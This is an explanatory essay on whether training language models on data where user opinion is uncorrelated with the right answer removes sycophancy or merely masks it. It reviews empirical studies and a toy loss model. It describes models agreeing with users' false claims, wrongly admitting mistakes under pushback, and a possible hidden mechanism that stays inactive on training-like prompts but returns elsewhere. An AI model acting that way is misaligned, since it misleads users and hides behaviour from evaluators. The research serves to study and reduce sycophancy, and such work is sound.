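# Does decorrelating user opinion from labels remove sycophancy or only hide it?

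## Sycophancy, spurious cues and hidden dispositions

Sycophancy is a language model's tendency to give the answer or judgement the user favours, because the user favours it, when it would otherwise say something else. For example, when asked whether it agrees that 1 + 1 = 956446, a Google Flan-PaLM model picks "Disagree". If the prompt first introduces the user as a professor of mathematics who agrees with the claim, the model tends to pick "Agree". *Simple Synthetic Data Reduces Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2023) tested 2,500 such false sums. With no opinion in the prompt, every model but the smallest rejected them close to 100% of the time, so ignorance of arithmetic cannot explain the change of answer.

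The same researchers proposed decorrelation as a remedy, which means further training on examples in which the user's opinion is statistically independent of the correct answer. Sycophancy scores generally fall after this training, but the model may either have lost the tendency or kept it while something stops it from showing. A test that resembles the training examples would not distinguish between these possibilities. The training may also aim at the wrong thing, since users are often right.

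Researchers disagree about how broadly to define sycophancy. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, use a narrow definition. They keep only questions that the model answers correctly, confidently and consistently across rewordings when the prompt contains no opinion, and they count a response as sycophantic agreement only if it then repeats a user's false claim. Li, Barry and colleagues (2026), in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, use a broader definition. The user must give a cue, the response must shift toward it, and the shift must weaken factual grounding, scrutiny of premises, calibration or a similar quality. A response can meet all three conditions without containing a false sentence, for instance by building on a bad premise without examining it.

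Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, trace the word "sycophancy" to the Greek for "fig" and "to show", and point out that it historically meant calculated insincerity for personal gain, which presumes a motive. The "because" in the definition above is a causal claim that doesn't presume a motive. It means that if the user's stated opinion changes while the rest of the prompt stays fixed, the answer changes with the opinion.

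### How preference training comes to reward agreement

A language model first learns to predict text from a very large corpus. Developers then fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, which adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its outputs. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, a second model learns to predict which response they prefer, and developers train the assistant to get high scores from that second model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the assistant directly on the pairs, without a model that predicts preferences. It raises the probability of the preferred response over the rejected one, relative to the probabilities that a frozen reference copy of the assistant assigns to each.

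Both methods reward whatever people prefer. To find out what that was, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, analysed 15,000 comparisons from a dataset Anthropic had used for training. They had GPT-4 describe each pair of responses by 23 features, such as which one was more truthful or more assertive, and fitted a regression to predict the human choice from these features. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one. Truthfulness also made a response more likely to be preferred, and no single feature changed that probability by more than about six percentage points.

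A modest bias in the data can still grow in training. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when it does. In an idealised version of RLHF, the new model is a reweighting of the old one:

$$\pi_\beta(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

Training multiplies the probability of each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ by a factor that grows with its learned reward $r$, then rescales, with $\beta$ setting the strength of the optimization. Suppose a model endorses a user's false belief 20% of the time, and the factor averages 2 for endorsing responses and 1 for correcting ones. After training, endorsements make up 0.4 out of 1.2, or a third. The general theorem is that agreement rises exactly when agreeing correlates positively with that factor among the responses the model already gives. Under light optimization, this means that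 agreeing responses earn a higher average reward than correcting ones. If the model almost never endorsed the false belief before training, there would be almost nothing to amplify, which leaves open how much of the mechanism predates preference training.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often the condition holds. They added a user's mistake to factual questions, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each, and scored them all with public reward models. The agreeing responses scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the prompts. Sampling more candidates and keeping the top-scoring one made sycophancy more frequent on those prompts and rarer on the others, as the theory predicts.

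A liking for flattery may not fully explain why people prefer agreeable responses. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, graded responses in three preference datasets and measured how much more often people preferred the more agreeable response than the less agreeable one. The margin was 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's data, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on responses, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which samples annotators across five countries. It was often largest where the user was right. On invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the margin was 23.4 points toward agreement in Chatbot Arena and 2.3 points against it in Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest, but did not test directly, that data full of valid claims may reward agreement for a good reason and still teach the model a broader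 link between agreement and reward.

### The user's opinion as a spurious feature

That last suggestion describes a familiar problem in machine learning. Suppose an image classifier is trained to tell cows from camels, and nearly every cow in the training photographs stands on grass and nearly every camel on sand. The classifier can score well by checking the background, but it will then label a cow on a beach as a camel. Grass is a spurious feature because it predicts the label in these photographs but does not make the animal a cow. Relying on such a feature is called taking a shortcut, and a high score on similar photographs does not show whether the classifier has taken one.

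A phrase such as "I think the answer is B" can act as a spurious cue, like the grass in photographs of cows, because it points to an answer without giving evidence for it. If most users in the training data are right, a model that has learned to agree will earn much the same reward as one that has learned to answer correctly, and the two will differ only when the user is wrong. Wei and colleagues group sycophancy with other biases of this sort, such as a model's tendency to choose "(A)" after seeing worked examples whose correct answer is always "(A)". The comparison also suggests the remedy, which is to add examples in which the user's opinion is wrong as often as it is right, just as one would add photographs of cows on beaches to break a classifier's reliance on grass.

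A user's opinion differs from a spurious cue, such as grass in pictures of cows, because an opinion is sometimes evidence. A mathematician's view of an unfamiliar lemma deserves some weight, though the same person's view of 1 + 1 deserves none, and users may be the only source on their own experiences. A model that gave every opinion zero weight would therefore ignore useful evidence. Li and colleagues accordingly don't count a response as sycophantic if it changes in light of new evidence. Sharma and colleagues, whose test prompts contain only a hesitant suggestion, concede that how far a model should update on a user's belief is "a nuanced question".

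The analogy is also strained because a classifier could discard all information about the background and improve, whereas a conversational model can't do this with opinions. In one test by Sharma and colleagues, the user attributes a John Donne poem to Sylvia Plath and asks for an analysis. A good response corrects the attribution, which requires the model to register what the user believes. Training should therefore aim to keep the opinion from unduly influencing the verdict, rather than to remove every trace of it from the model. Checking for this requires some care in interpreting the model's internals.

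### Representing an opinion, using it, and being disposed to use it

Each layer of a language model computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token (piece of text) in the prompt. Attention heads within each layer copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, so a head could carry the user's suggested answer to the place where the model is about to produce its own. A probe is a small classifier trained to read a property from the activations, such as which answer the user favours. Researchers often report how well a probe works as an AUROC, a score that is 0.5 for guessing and 1.0 for perfect separation.

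A successful probe shows that the information is present in the model, but not that the model uses it. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (Zare, 2026) applies standards proposed by Herrmann and Levinstein (2025) for when an internal state counts as a genuine representation. One standard, called use, requires the state to play its characteristic role in determining the output, which can be tested by altering the state and seeing whether behaviour changes systematically. A probe chosen for accuracy alone can fail this test because it may detect some other property that happens to coincide with the one of interest.

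Activation patching is a common way to run such a test. Researchers run the model on two prompts that differ only in the user's opinion, copy part of the internal state from one run into the other, and check whether the answer changes. If copying the output of a few attention heads flips the answer, those heads carry the opinion's influence. Researchers use the term "circuit" for a small set of components, identified in this way, that together carry out a computation.

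The experiments by Vennemeyer and colleagues show why both kinds of evidence matter. They compared cases where the response repeats a user's false claim with cases where it repeats a true one. In Qwen3-30B, an open-weight model, the activations separated the two only moderately in the early layers, with an AUROC of about 0.6 to 0.8, but the score exceeded 0.97 by the middle layers. Because a model can represent two things along different directions without using them separately, they also added the direction for sycophantic agreement to the activations while the model ran, a technique known as steering. Sycophantic agreement rose, and agreement with correct users hardly changed. This is evidence that the model uses the two separately, but what the direction represents remains uncertain. The two kinds of agreement differ in these data only in whether the user's claim is true, so the direction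 may partly track whether the claim is false.

Even a clear demonstration that a model uses a cue covers only the prompts in the experiment. Calling a model sycophantic ascribes a disposition to it, which concerns how it would behave across many situations, including ones that never arise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) describes a proposal by David Manley and Ryan Wasserman that fits this case well: a thing has a disposition if it would show the behaviour in a suitable proportion of the relevant circumstances. Many dispositions also have several triggers. For example, a fragile glass may break when struck, twisted or shaken.

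Sycophancy has several triggers too. Sharma and colleagues found that assistants praised a text more when the user claimed to like it, and repeated users' misattributions of poems. A tentative wrong suggestion cut the accuracy of LLaMA 2 by up to 27%. When the user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. It isn't obvious that a single disposition causes all of these behaviors. When the same researchers optimized responses against the preference model used to train Claude 2, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased. A model could therefore stop deferring to "I think the answer is B" and still give way to "Are you sure?".

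### What "hidden" would mean

A standard philosophical example of a disposition that doesn't show is a glass wrapped in packing material. The glass will survive a knock, yet most people would still call it fragile, because the packing only masks the fragility. Turyn, in *On dispositional masks*, defines a mask by three conditions. The mask is present, the object keeps the property that underlies the disposition but shows the behaviour less often or less strongly than it would without the mask, and the mask helps cause that difference.

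Applied to a trained model, this separates two hypotheses. If training removed the sycophancy, the mechanism that let the user's opinion change the answer is gone or no longer has that effect. If training hid it, that mechanism is intact and something new counteracts it. For example, the attention heads might still carry the user's opinion to the point of decision, while a later component cancels its effect whenever the prompt looks like the training data. On a prompt that looked different, the cancelling would fail and the sycophancy would return. A lower rate of sycophantic answers fits both hypotheses, and so does a rate of zero on one family of prompts. Zare likewise argues that approved outputs are not enough to show alignment in general, and that one needs evidence that the disposition holds up under perturbation and in unfamiliar conditions.

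Packing material sits outside the glass it protects, but fine-tuning changes the model itself. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) objects to the picture of fine-tuning as a detachable filter over a neutral core, because fine-tuning updates the same parameters that encode the model's knowledge and skills. Any mask that fine-tuning produces must then be part of the model, and philosophers disagree about whether part of an object can mask that object's own disposition. *Having a Disposition and Making a Contribution* (Johansen, 2025) defends a theory on which it can. The standard example is Lauren Ashwell's poisonous berry with an indigestible skin, which people can swallow safely as long as the skin stays whole. Sungho Choi argues that an object with such a built-in safeguard lacks the disposition. On Choi's view, a model whose own parameters reliably block the influence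 of the user's opinion is not sycophantic, even if it still contains the mechanism that used to make it so.

Much of that dispute is about whether to call a model sycophantic if it retains a mechanism for deferring to users but no longer uses it. Both sides can agree that the mechanism is still there in such a model and could be reactivated, which is what matters to anyone who deploys it. The empirical questions are whether decorrelating user opinion from labels leaves the mechanism intact, and how small a change would reactivate it.

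The strength of the intervention matters because a strong enough one can produce behaviour in something that was never disposed to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this mimicking, after David Lewis's example of a styrofoam dish that isn't fragile but breaks when struck, because someone who hates styrofoam hears the sound and tears it apart. Steering can work in a similar way. On the questions that Vennemeyer and colleagues selected, the unsteered model showed sycophantic agreement close to 0% of the time, and adding their direction made it appear. That alone doesn't show that the model had a masked disposition to sycophancy. To argue for one, we would want to compare the trained model with a model that never had the tendency, and find that the trained model becomes sycophantic under much weaker steering.

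## How training data are built so that the user's opinion predicts nothing

Wei and colleagues published a method in 2023 that requires no human judgements about sycophancy. It takes claims already known to be true or false, adds an invented user who agrees or disagrees at random, and trains the model to give the correct answer in either case. The effect on the model's tendency to defer to users depends on exactly what the examples reward, and small choices in building them matter.

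### Claims with known answers and an invented professor

The claims come from 17 public datasets for language tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a review or deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Each dataset pairs texts with labels; one might label "this movie is great" as positive sentiment. Wei and colleagues turned such a pair into a true claim by stating that the text has the label, or into a false claim by stating that it doesn't. The datasets contain about 1.7 million usable pairs.

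Each claim then fills a slot in a fixed template. The user gives a name and an age, claims a professorship and a PhD in linguistics, agrees or disagrees with the claim, and asks whether the model agrees. These are the parts that vary, with the values from one of the published examples:

| Part of the prompt | Where it comes from | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Random, from a list of 10,000 | Daniel Acevedo |
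| Age | Random, from 30 to 90 | 69 |
| Employer and source of PhD | Random, from ten leading universities | Stanford University, MIT |
| Claim | A dataset pair, made true or false at random | "this movie is great" is positive sentiment |
| User's opinion | Random | Disagree |
| Order of the choices | Random | (A) Agree, (B) Disagree |
| Target answer | The truth of the claim | (A) Agree |

Acevedo is wrong here, so the model has to contradict a Stanford professor to match the target. If the random draw had made Acevedo agree, the target would still have been (A). Over the whole dataset,

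$$P(\text{claim is true} \mid \text{user agrees}) = P(\text{claim is true} \mid \text{user disagrees})$$

and both sides equal about one half. A model that always sides with the user is right half the time, and so is a model that always contradicts the user. To do better, it has to judge the claim.

Wei and colleagues then drew 100,000 examples at random. They removed the user's introduction and opinion from each prompt, asked the model about the claim alone, and discarded the example if the model got it wrong. Each model therefore trained on a different subset. The opinion stays uninformative in these subsets because it was assigned at random and the filtering did not depend on it.

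Finally, they mixed the generated examples with ordinary instruction-following data at a ratio of five to one, so that the models would not forget their earlier training, and fine-tuned each model for 1,000 steps. Fine-tuning took about 20 minutes on 64 of Google's TPU chips for the smallest model and six hours on 512 chips for the largest.

### What changed in Flan-PaLM

Wei and colleagues applied the recipe to four Flan-PaLM models with between 8 billion and 540 billion parameters. One set of tests gave the models a short biography that revealed the user's view, then asked for their opinion on a question without a correct answer. The questions came from surveys on language research and philosophy and from a political quiz. After training, the models repeated the user's view 4.7% to 10.0% less often. Since the training data contained only claims with clear answers, this is some evidence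 that the effect extends to questions without them. The effect is modest, however. Instruction tuning had increased how often the 8B model repeated users' views by 26.0% over its base model, and decorrelation lowered the rate by 8.8%.

As a control, Wei and colleagues deleted the biographies. The models then showed no strong preference for the answers those users would have liked, either before or after training. This supports the reading that the training changed how the models respond to opinions and did not simply change their own views on politics or philosophy.

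On the false sums described earlier, the three larger models became almost perfectly accurate whether or not the user endorsed the sum, even though the generated examples contained no mathematics. The 8B model instead agreed with every false sum.

The improvement was largest on the sums and the language-research survey, whose prompts resemble the training template, and smaller on the philosophy and politics questions, whose prompts don't. That pattern suggests that some of the learning was tied to the template's wording, though the subjects differ as well. Accuracy on the sums changed mostly in the first 500 training steps and then held steady. On the opinion questions, sycophancy fell for about 1,000 steps, then began to rise slowly as training continued on the same data. Wei and colleagues suggest that the data are simple enough to learn quickly, and advise stopping early. Still, the rise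 is hard to reconcile with the idea that every further step reduces sycophancy.

The training had little effect on general ability. Scores on two broad benchmarks, MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard, changed by −1.6% to +0.6%, within the range that further instruction tuning alone produced.

Wei and colleagues name two main limits. All of their training and test prompts follow one conversational format, so they don't know whether the results hold in others. They also never tested whether the models would agree with correct sums, because in preliminary trials the models could not reliably recognise a correct sum even with no opinion in the prompt. This second gap is serious because the user is always wrong in the sums test and "Disagree" is always the right answer, so a model that rejected every sum, or contradicted every user, would also score perfectly. The balanced training data should discourage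 both habits, but the test can't detect them.

The template also makes every user a professor, so a model might learn to discount professors and still defer to everyone else. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) reports results that make this somewhat less worrying. A bare opinion made models agree with incorrect beliefs 63.7% of the time on average, and presenting the user as a beginner or an expert changed the rate by at most 4.4% for any model. Credentials seem to matter much less than the opinion itself, at least in models that have not been trained on many examples of mistaken professors.

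### Why the model has to know the answer already

The method depends on filtering out claims that the model can't classify as true or false. Suppose the claim is "foo + bar = baz". The target is sometimes "Agree" and sometimes "Disagree", and neither the claim nor the user's opinion helps the model predict which, so the best it can do is give each answer a probability of one half. Many examples like this would train the model to answer at random whenever a user states an opinion. When the model can classify the claim, its classification predicts the target and the user's opinion doesn't, so training strengthens its reliance on that classification.

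Wei and colleagues tested the filtering by repeating the training on the three smaller models with weaker filters or none. With full filtering, the standard 62B model reached close to perfect accuracy on the false sums, but without filtering it behaved erratically. The 8B model agreed with the false sums however strictly they filtered. It had scored close to chance on the training claims without a user's opinion attached, so the examples that passed its filter were probably lucky guesses, and filtering could not help it.

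After filtering, the correct answer in every remaining example is the one the model gave when it saw no opinion. Training on these examples therefore teaches the model to answer as though the opinion were absent. Consistency training teaches the same thing directly, without using labels.

If the method needs a model that can already judge the claim, it should work less well on harder material. *BrokenMath* (2025), which adapted the method to mathematical problems with false premises, reports such a result. Fine-tuning Qwen3-4B, an open-weight model with 4 billion parameters, on about 13,000 examples reduced sycophancy only from 55.5% to 50.9%. The trained model noticed false premises more often, but it frequently failed to work out what the correct problem should have been. The difficulty of the mathematics may not be the whole explanation, because 90% of the examples targeted sycophancy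 and only 10% were valid problems, which is not the balance Wei and colleagues recommend.

The recipe can leave models highly sycophantic, even on the original opinion tests. *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026) used it as a baseline on Google's Gemma-2 models. After the training, the 9B model scored 98.6% on the language-research survey, 74.6% on politics and 98.7% on philosophy, where higher scores mean more sycophancy. The 2B model scored about 49%, 49% and 80% on the same tests. These scores describe the models after training, so they don't measure how much sycophancy the training removed.

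### Rewarding independence directly

Fine-tuning of this kind shows the model a correct response and makes that response more likely. *Making Bias Non-Predictive* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) instead uses rewards to train the model on answers it writes itself. The method, called Epistemic Independence Training, is designed for language models that judge other models' work. The training examples contain "bandwagon cues", which are claims about popular opinion such as "90% of people believe option X is better". The cue points to the correct option in half of the examples and to a wrong one in the other half.

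The training questions offer two options each and cover mathematics, physics, law and chemistry. For each question the model writes eight responses, and the training raises the probability of those that earn more than the average of the eight. A response earns 0.1 for showing its reasoning in the required format. The rest of the reward depends on both the answer and the cue:

| | Model answers correctly | Model answers wrongly |
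|---|---|---|
| Cue points to the correct option | 1.0 | −0.3 |
| Cue points to the wrong option | 1.5 | −0.5 |

A correct answer earns 1.0, with a bonus of 0.5 for resisting a wrong cue. The model loses 0.5 for following a wrong cue and 0.3 for rejecting a right one. Agreeing with a right cue earns no bonus, because a bonus might teach the model to follow cues in general.

Wang and colleagues argue that the best policy under this rule has to ignore the cue entirely. That is true for a model that knows the answer, but not for one that is unsure. Let $p$ be the probability, by the model's own lights, that the cued option is correct. Leaving aside the reward for format, the expected rewards are

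$$\text{cued option: } p - 0.5(1-p) \qquad\qquad \text{other option: } 1.5(1-p) - 0.3p$$

The cued option has the higher expected reward only when $p$ exceeds $2/3.3$, or about 61%. At even odds, its expected reward is 0.25, compared with 0.6 for the other option. So although the cue carries no information about the answer, the reward favours choosing the other option whenever the model is unsure.

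This asymmetry seems to account for much of the improvement. When Wang and colleagues removed the bonuses and penalties that depend on the cue, 65.8% of answers stayed the same after they added a wrong bandwagon cue, barely above the 63.6% they measured before any training. With the full reward, 80.0% stayed the same. In this experiment, then, making the cue uninformative had little effect without a specific incentive to resist it.

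The balance in the data also mattered. In another variation, the cue was wrong in every training example, and the model learned to oppose it. The share of unchanged answers rose to 84.2% under wrong cues but fell from 90.4% to 71.2% under right cues. With balanced data, the share under right cues stayed at 89.7% and accuracy rose from 83.8% to 91.9%, so the incentive to oppose the cue did not produce an obvious contrarian habit on questions like these.

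### How far the bandwagon training carried over

Wang and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B on 432 questions from subjects absent from training. They also used two kinds of cue that the model had not trained on: authority cues, which attribute an answer to experts or research, and distraction cues, which add an irrelevant personal detail. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same model on written demonstrations using the same bandwagon data.

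| Qwen3-4B, % | Before training | Fine-tuning on demonstrations | Epistemic Independence Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, no cue | 77.0 | 82.0 | 84.4 |
| Accuracy, wrong bandwagon cue | 70.1 | 80.5 | 83.3 |
| Accuracy, wrong authority cue | 73.1 | 74.2 | 75.6 |
| Accuracy, distraction | 45.9 | 80.5 | 85.0 |
| Answers unchanged, wrong bandwagon cue | 63.6 | 68.8 | 80.0 |
| Answers unchanged, wrong authority cue | 68.5 | 68.8 | 72.9 |
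| Answers unchanged, distraction | 40.6 | 71.1 | 79.7 |

Training greatly reduced the effect of the cue it used. A wrong bandwagon cue lowered the model's accuracy by 6.9 points before training and by 1.1 points afterwards.

The claim of transfer to new cues is weaker than it looks in the table. The most striking gain is on distraction cues, which are statements such as that a person enjoys Italian food. These favour no option, so ignoring them has little to do with resisting an opinion. The starting figure of 40.6% is also suspiciously low. When Wang and colleagues added a distraction, the untrained model kept 91.4% of its answers on a ten-option version of the same benchmark and 96.2% on MedQA's medical questions. The distraction figures before training are almost identical on the validation and test sets, which contain different questions, so one set of numbers may be a copying error.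 Fine-tuning on demonstrations also produced most of the same gain.

Authority cues are a better test because, like a user's opinion, they recommend an answer. The share of unchanged answers rose by 4.4 points, and three training runs with different random seeds averaged 73.7%, so the gain is small but probably real. The accuracy results give less support. The trained model was better at the questions, but a wrong authority cue lowered its accuracy by 8.8 points, compared with 3.9 for the original model.

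The method worked better on other question sets. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a passage, a wrong authority cue lowered accuracy by 53.5 points before training and 42.0 points after. But the trained model still answered only 43.0% of the questions correctly with the cue, compared with 85.0% without it. Training on one kind of social pressure seems to have given the model partial resistance to another, and very little on some questions.

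Wang and colleagues also checked whether the trained model had become too sceptical, by adding authority cues that were always right. These cues raised its accuracy by 12.7 points, compared with 7.3 before training. They take this as a sign that the model verifies what authorities claim. But deferring to an authority that is always right would also raise accuracy, so this test can't distinguish verification from deference.

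The models' written reasoning is more informative about what imitation teaches. Wang and colleagues examined 50 responses from each model. After fine-tuning on demonstrations, 89% of responses contained phrases about thinking independently, but only 12% included an explicit check of the answer. In one, the model wrote that it should not let popular opinion influence its judgement, then chose the wrong answer without doing any of the chemistry. A model's statement that it is ignoring an opinion is therefore poor evidence that it is doing so. After Epistemic Independence Training, 91% of responses included an explicit check. Wang and colleagues caution that the two methods differ in several ways, so the switch to rewards may not be the only cause.

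### The original recipe on a newer model

Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, reran Wei and colleagues' original recipe as a comparison for a method of their own that needs no labels. The rerun produced much larger reductions in sycophancy than Wei and colleagues had found on opinion questions. Their own method samples a group of responses from the model and rewards an answer for being more common in the group than the responses predicted, an idea from a survey technique called the Bayesian Truth Serum.

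The researchers used SmolLM3-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, and 1,000 true/false questions on general knowledge, each paired with a statement of a user's opinion. Their sycophancy score is the fraction of questions on which adding this statement changes the model's answer. For the rerun, they fine-tuned the model on 800 questions, each with and without the statement, using the correct answer as the target in both cases.

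On the 100 test questions, the score fell from 0.24 to 0.01. Accuracy with the user's statement present rose from 77% to 99%, and accuracy without it hardly changed. Mytsyk and colleagues then tested a second system prompt (the standing instructions that precede the user's message) that also asked the model to predict how other people would answer. The model had not been trained on this format, but its score still fell from 0.27 to 0.02. Mytsyk and colleagues' own method reached 0.04 and 0.07 on the same two tests and used roughly 80 times as much computation.

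The evidence is weaker than these figures suggest. It comes from one training run, and the same version of the model still changed its answer on 9% of the 100 questions that Mytsyk and colleagues had set aside for deciding when to stop training. They also ran a test in which the user keeps pushing back over five turns, but only on their own method, because two of the three rival methods handle only single exchanges. So there is no result for the synthetic-data recipe under repeated pressure.

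More seriously, this rerun doesn't decorrelate opinion from truth. Mytsyk and colleagues note in an appendix that they wrote the user statements to push against the correct answer. An opinion that is always wrong is as informative as one that is always right, so a model could match every target by doing the opposite of what the user suggests. The user statements in the test questions also push against the correct answer, so a model using this shortcut would get a perfect score. The results contain a faint hint of this shortcut. On the questions used to decide when to stop training, the trained model was right 95% of the time with the misleading statement and 90% without it, whereas a model that ignored the statement should do equally well in both conditions. The test set shows no such gap, and a difference of five questions out of 100 could easily be chance. But Wang and colleagues' model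 did learn to oppose the cue when every cue in its training data was wrong, so a score of 0.01 on this test is weak evidence that a model has learned to ignore the user's opinion.

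## Removed, hidden or wrongly targeted: three answers and what the training loss allows

Decorrelating user opinion from labels may remove sycophancy, hide it or target the wrong thing, and each view has defenders. The training loss is compatible with all three, and a model simple enough to solve by hand shows why.

### The case for each view

Wang and colleagues argue for removal. On their account, models learned to follow social cues because these cues went along with positive feedback in earlier training. As long as a cue predicts reward even weakly, the best policy may use it. Once it predicts nothing, the only way to earn more is to work out the answer. They call the resulting property epistemic independence and define it as

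$$P(Y \mid X, B) = P(Y \mid X) \quad \text{for every } B$$

where $X$ is the question, $B$ the cue and $Y$ the model's answer. Their main evidence that the lesson is general is the transfer to cues absent from training, which was strongest for distracting details and weaker for claims about authority. Their training did not help with a bias toward whichever option comes first, and they infer that the model learned to discount distracting or persuasive content without learning to ignore irrelevant features in general. They also restrict the guarantee to the cue they inserted, since the model may still use other shortcuts in the data.

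Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, argues that training "masks but does not remove" the circuit behind sycophancy. Pandey's experiments suggest that a sycophantic model detects the user's error, using the same attention heads that it uses for any false statement, and that later components produce agreement anyway. If so, training could weaken only that last step, and a prompt that restored it would bring the sycophancy back. Pandey's training data balanced right and wrong users, so the argument applies directly to decorrelation.

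This argument has a gap, though. The heads that Pandey finds after training carry a signal that a statement is wrong, and silencing them makes a model more sycophantic. But a model that had truly lost its sycophancy would need that signal too. To support the hiding view, we would want evidence that the route from the user's opinion to the answer still exists after training.

In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) object to the aim of simply making models yield less. They distinguish unsupported yielding, where a model abandons a correct answer because the user objects without offering anything new, from rational updating, where it corrects a wrong answer after receiving relevant evidence. They call anti-sycophancy a "selectivity problem" because a good method has to reduce the first and preserve the second. In their experiments, training against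 yielding often reduced updating as well, sometimes even when the data rewarded both resisting unsupported objections and updating on evidence.

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, give a reason to expect this. They propose that models defer to users mostly because models revise their answers in response to any claim in the prompt and give the user's claims too much weight. They gave four models from OpenAI and Anthropic multiple-choice questions along with a claim supporting a wrong answer. The models followed the claim far more often when it came from an apparently credible outside source than when it came from the user. Telling a model that only a private grader, never the user, would see its answer made little difference to how far the user's false claim moved it. This result is hard to explain if the model agrees in order to please.

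The same study found that models that resist users also resist credible sources. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's position 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. When a credible source took the same position, Opus 5 adopted it 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5. On half of these questions, the model had first answered wrongly and the user or source offered the right answer.

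Shapira, Cheng and Orgad also tested whether sycophancy and accepting corrections from reliable sources depend on the same weights in two smaller open-weight models. They used examples of sycophancy to choose 1,000 weights out of billions and set them to zero. Sycophancy fell and general ability barely changed, but the models also accepted fewer corrections from reliable sources. When the researchers chose the weights again using only claims from reliable sources, about a third of the original 1,000 were selected, compared with 70–85% when they repeated the sycophancy selection with new examples. The two behaviours therefore share some weights but apparently not all, so a method might be able to separate them.

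### What each view predicts

Removal and hiding are rival accounts of what happened inside the model. The claim that the training has the wrong target is compatible with either, since a model could lose its sycophancy completely and still be worse for it. Even so, the views lead to different expectations:

| | Removed | Hidden | Wrongly targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| New kinds of cue | Resistance carries over | Sycophancy returns where prompts stop resembling the training data | Resistance may carry over, along with resistance to good evidence |
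| Inside the model | The user's opinion no longer has a working route to the answer | The route is intact, and something blocks or offsets it | The route also serves ordinary updating |
| Retraining | Sycophancy is as slow to learn as in a model that never had it | Sycophancy returns after a little training, perhaps on unrelated data | Training that restores updating brings some sycophancy back |
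| Users who are right | The model does as well as it would with no opinion in the prompt | The same on familiar prompts, with more agreement elsewhere | The model rejects corrections that it should accept |

Success on new cues is weaker evidence for removal than it may seem. In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) studied four kinds of cue that point to a wrong option: a user's suggestion, a fake earlier answer attributed to the model, an irrelevant fact about the option, and a worked example with the wrong label. In three models, they reset the outputs of eight attention heads to their values without the cue. This reversed 69–92% of the answers the cues had changed, while resetting eight random heads reversed at most 8%. If several cues act through the same few heads, blocking those heads would produce resistance to all of those cues, even if the block were temporary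 or depended on the type of prompt.

A failure on a new cue is also ambiguous. The training may have hidden a general tendency, or the new cue may work through a separate mechanism that the training didn't affect. The second explanation is a real possibility, because Gupta and colleagues found that their circuit plays only a modest role in sycophancy outside multiple-choice questions.

Their results on retraining are more suggestive. The heads already exist in models that have had no assistant training. When the researchers fine-tuned one such model, Llama-3.1-8B, on about 200 ordinary assistant examples without cues, it began to follow cues in chat format at least as often as a fully fine-tuned model. A small amount of unrelated training can therefore bring an existing circuit into use. The comparison with the original model is imperfect because that model rarely answered correctly in chat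 format, which left few correct answers for a cue to change.

### A model with two numbers

When a model answers a question with two options and gives one answer probability $p$, the log-odds of that answer are $\ln(p/(1-p))$. Log-odds of 0 mean a probability of 50%, and log-odds of 1 mean about 73%. If $a$ is the strength of the model's own evidence for the correct answer and $b$ is the influence of the user's opinion, the log-odds of the correct answer are $a + b$ when the user is right and $a - b$ when the user is wrong.

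Suppose $a = 1$ and $b = 2$. With no opinion in the prompt, the model gives the correct answer a probability of 73%. A user who is right raises this to 95%, and a user who is wrong lowers it to 27%. The model is sycophantic because a mistaken user can switch it from favouring the correct answer to favouring the wrong one.

Decorrelated data contain right and wrong users in equal numbers. The usual training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct answer, which averages

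$$L(b) = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\left(1 + e^{-(a+b)}\right) + \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\left(1 + e^{-(a-b)}\right)$$

At $b = 2$, the loss is about 0.68, barely better than the 0.69 that a model would get by always giving even odds. At $b = 0$, it falls to 0.31. Training changes $b$ according to the gradient, which is the slope of the loss:

$$\frac{dL}{db} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[P(\text{error} \mid \text{user wrong}) - P(\text{error} \mid \text{user right})\right]$$

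At $b = 2$, the slope is half the difference between 0.73 and 0.05, or 0.34, so training reduces $b$. At $b = 0$, the model is equally likely to err with either kind of user, so the slope is zero and $b$ stops changing. A negative $b$, which means contradicting users, raises the loss as much as a positive $b$ of the same size. This depends on the balance in the data. If every user were wrong, the loss would keep falling as $b$ became more negative.

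So far this supports the removal view. For a given $a$, the loss has a single minimum at $b = 0$, and training leads there. But the user's opinion can affect this model only through $b$. A language model has billions of parameters, and many of them could change how the opinion affects the answer.

### Other routes to the same loss

Suppose the model can also detect whether a prompt resembles its training data. We can replace $b$ with $gb$, where the gate $g$ is 0 on prompts that resemble the training data and 1 on all others. On the training data, the log-odds are now $a$ whatever the user thinks, so the loss is again 0.31, even though $b$ is still 2. Because $b$ no longer affects the answer to any training prompt, its gradient is zero, and more training on the same data would not change it. On other prompts, $g$ would be 1, and a mistaken user would again lower the probability of the correct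 answer to 27%.

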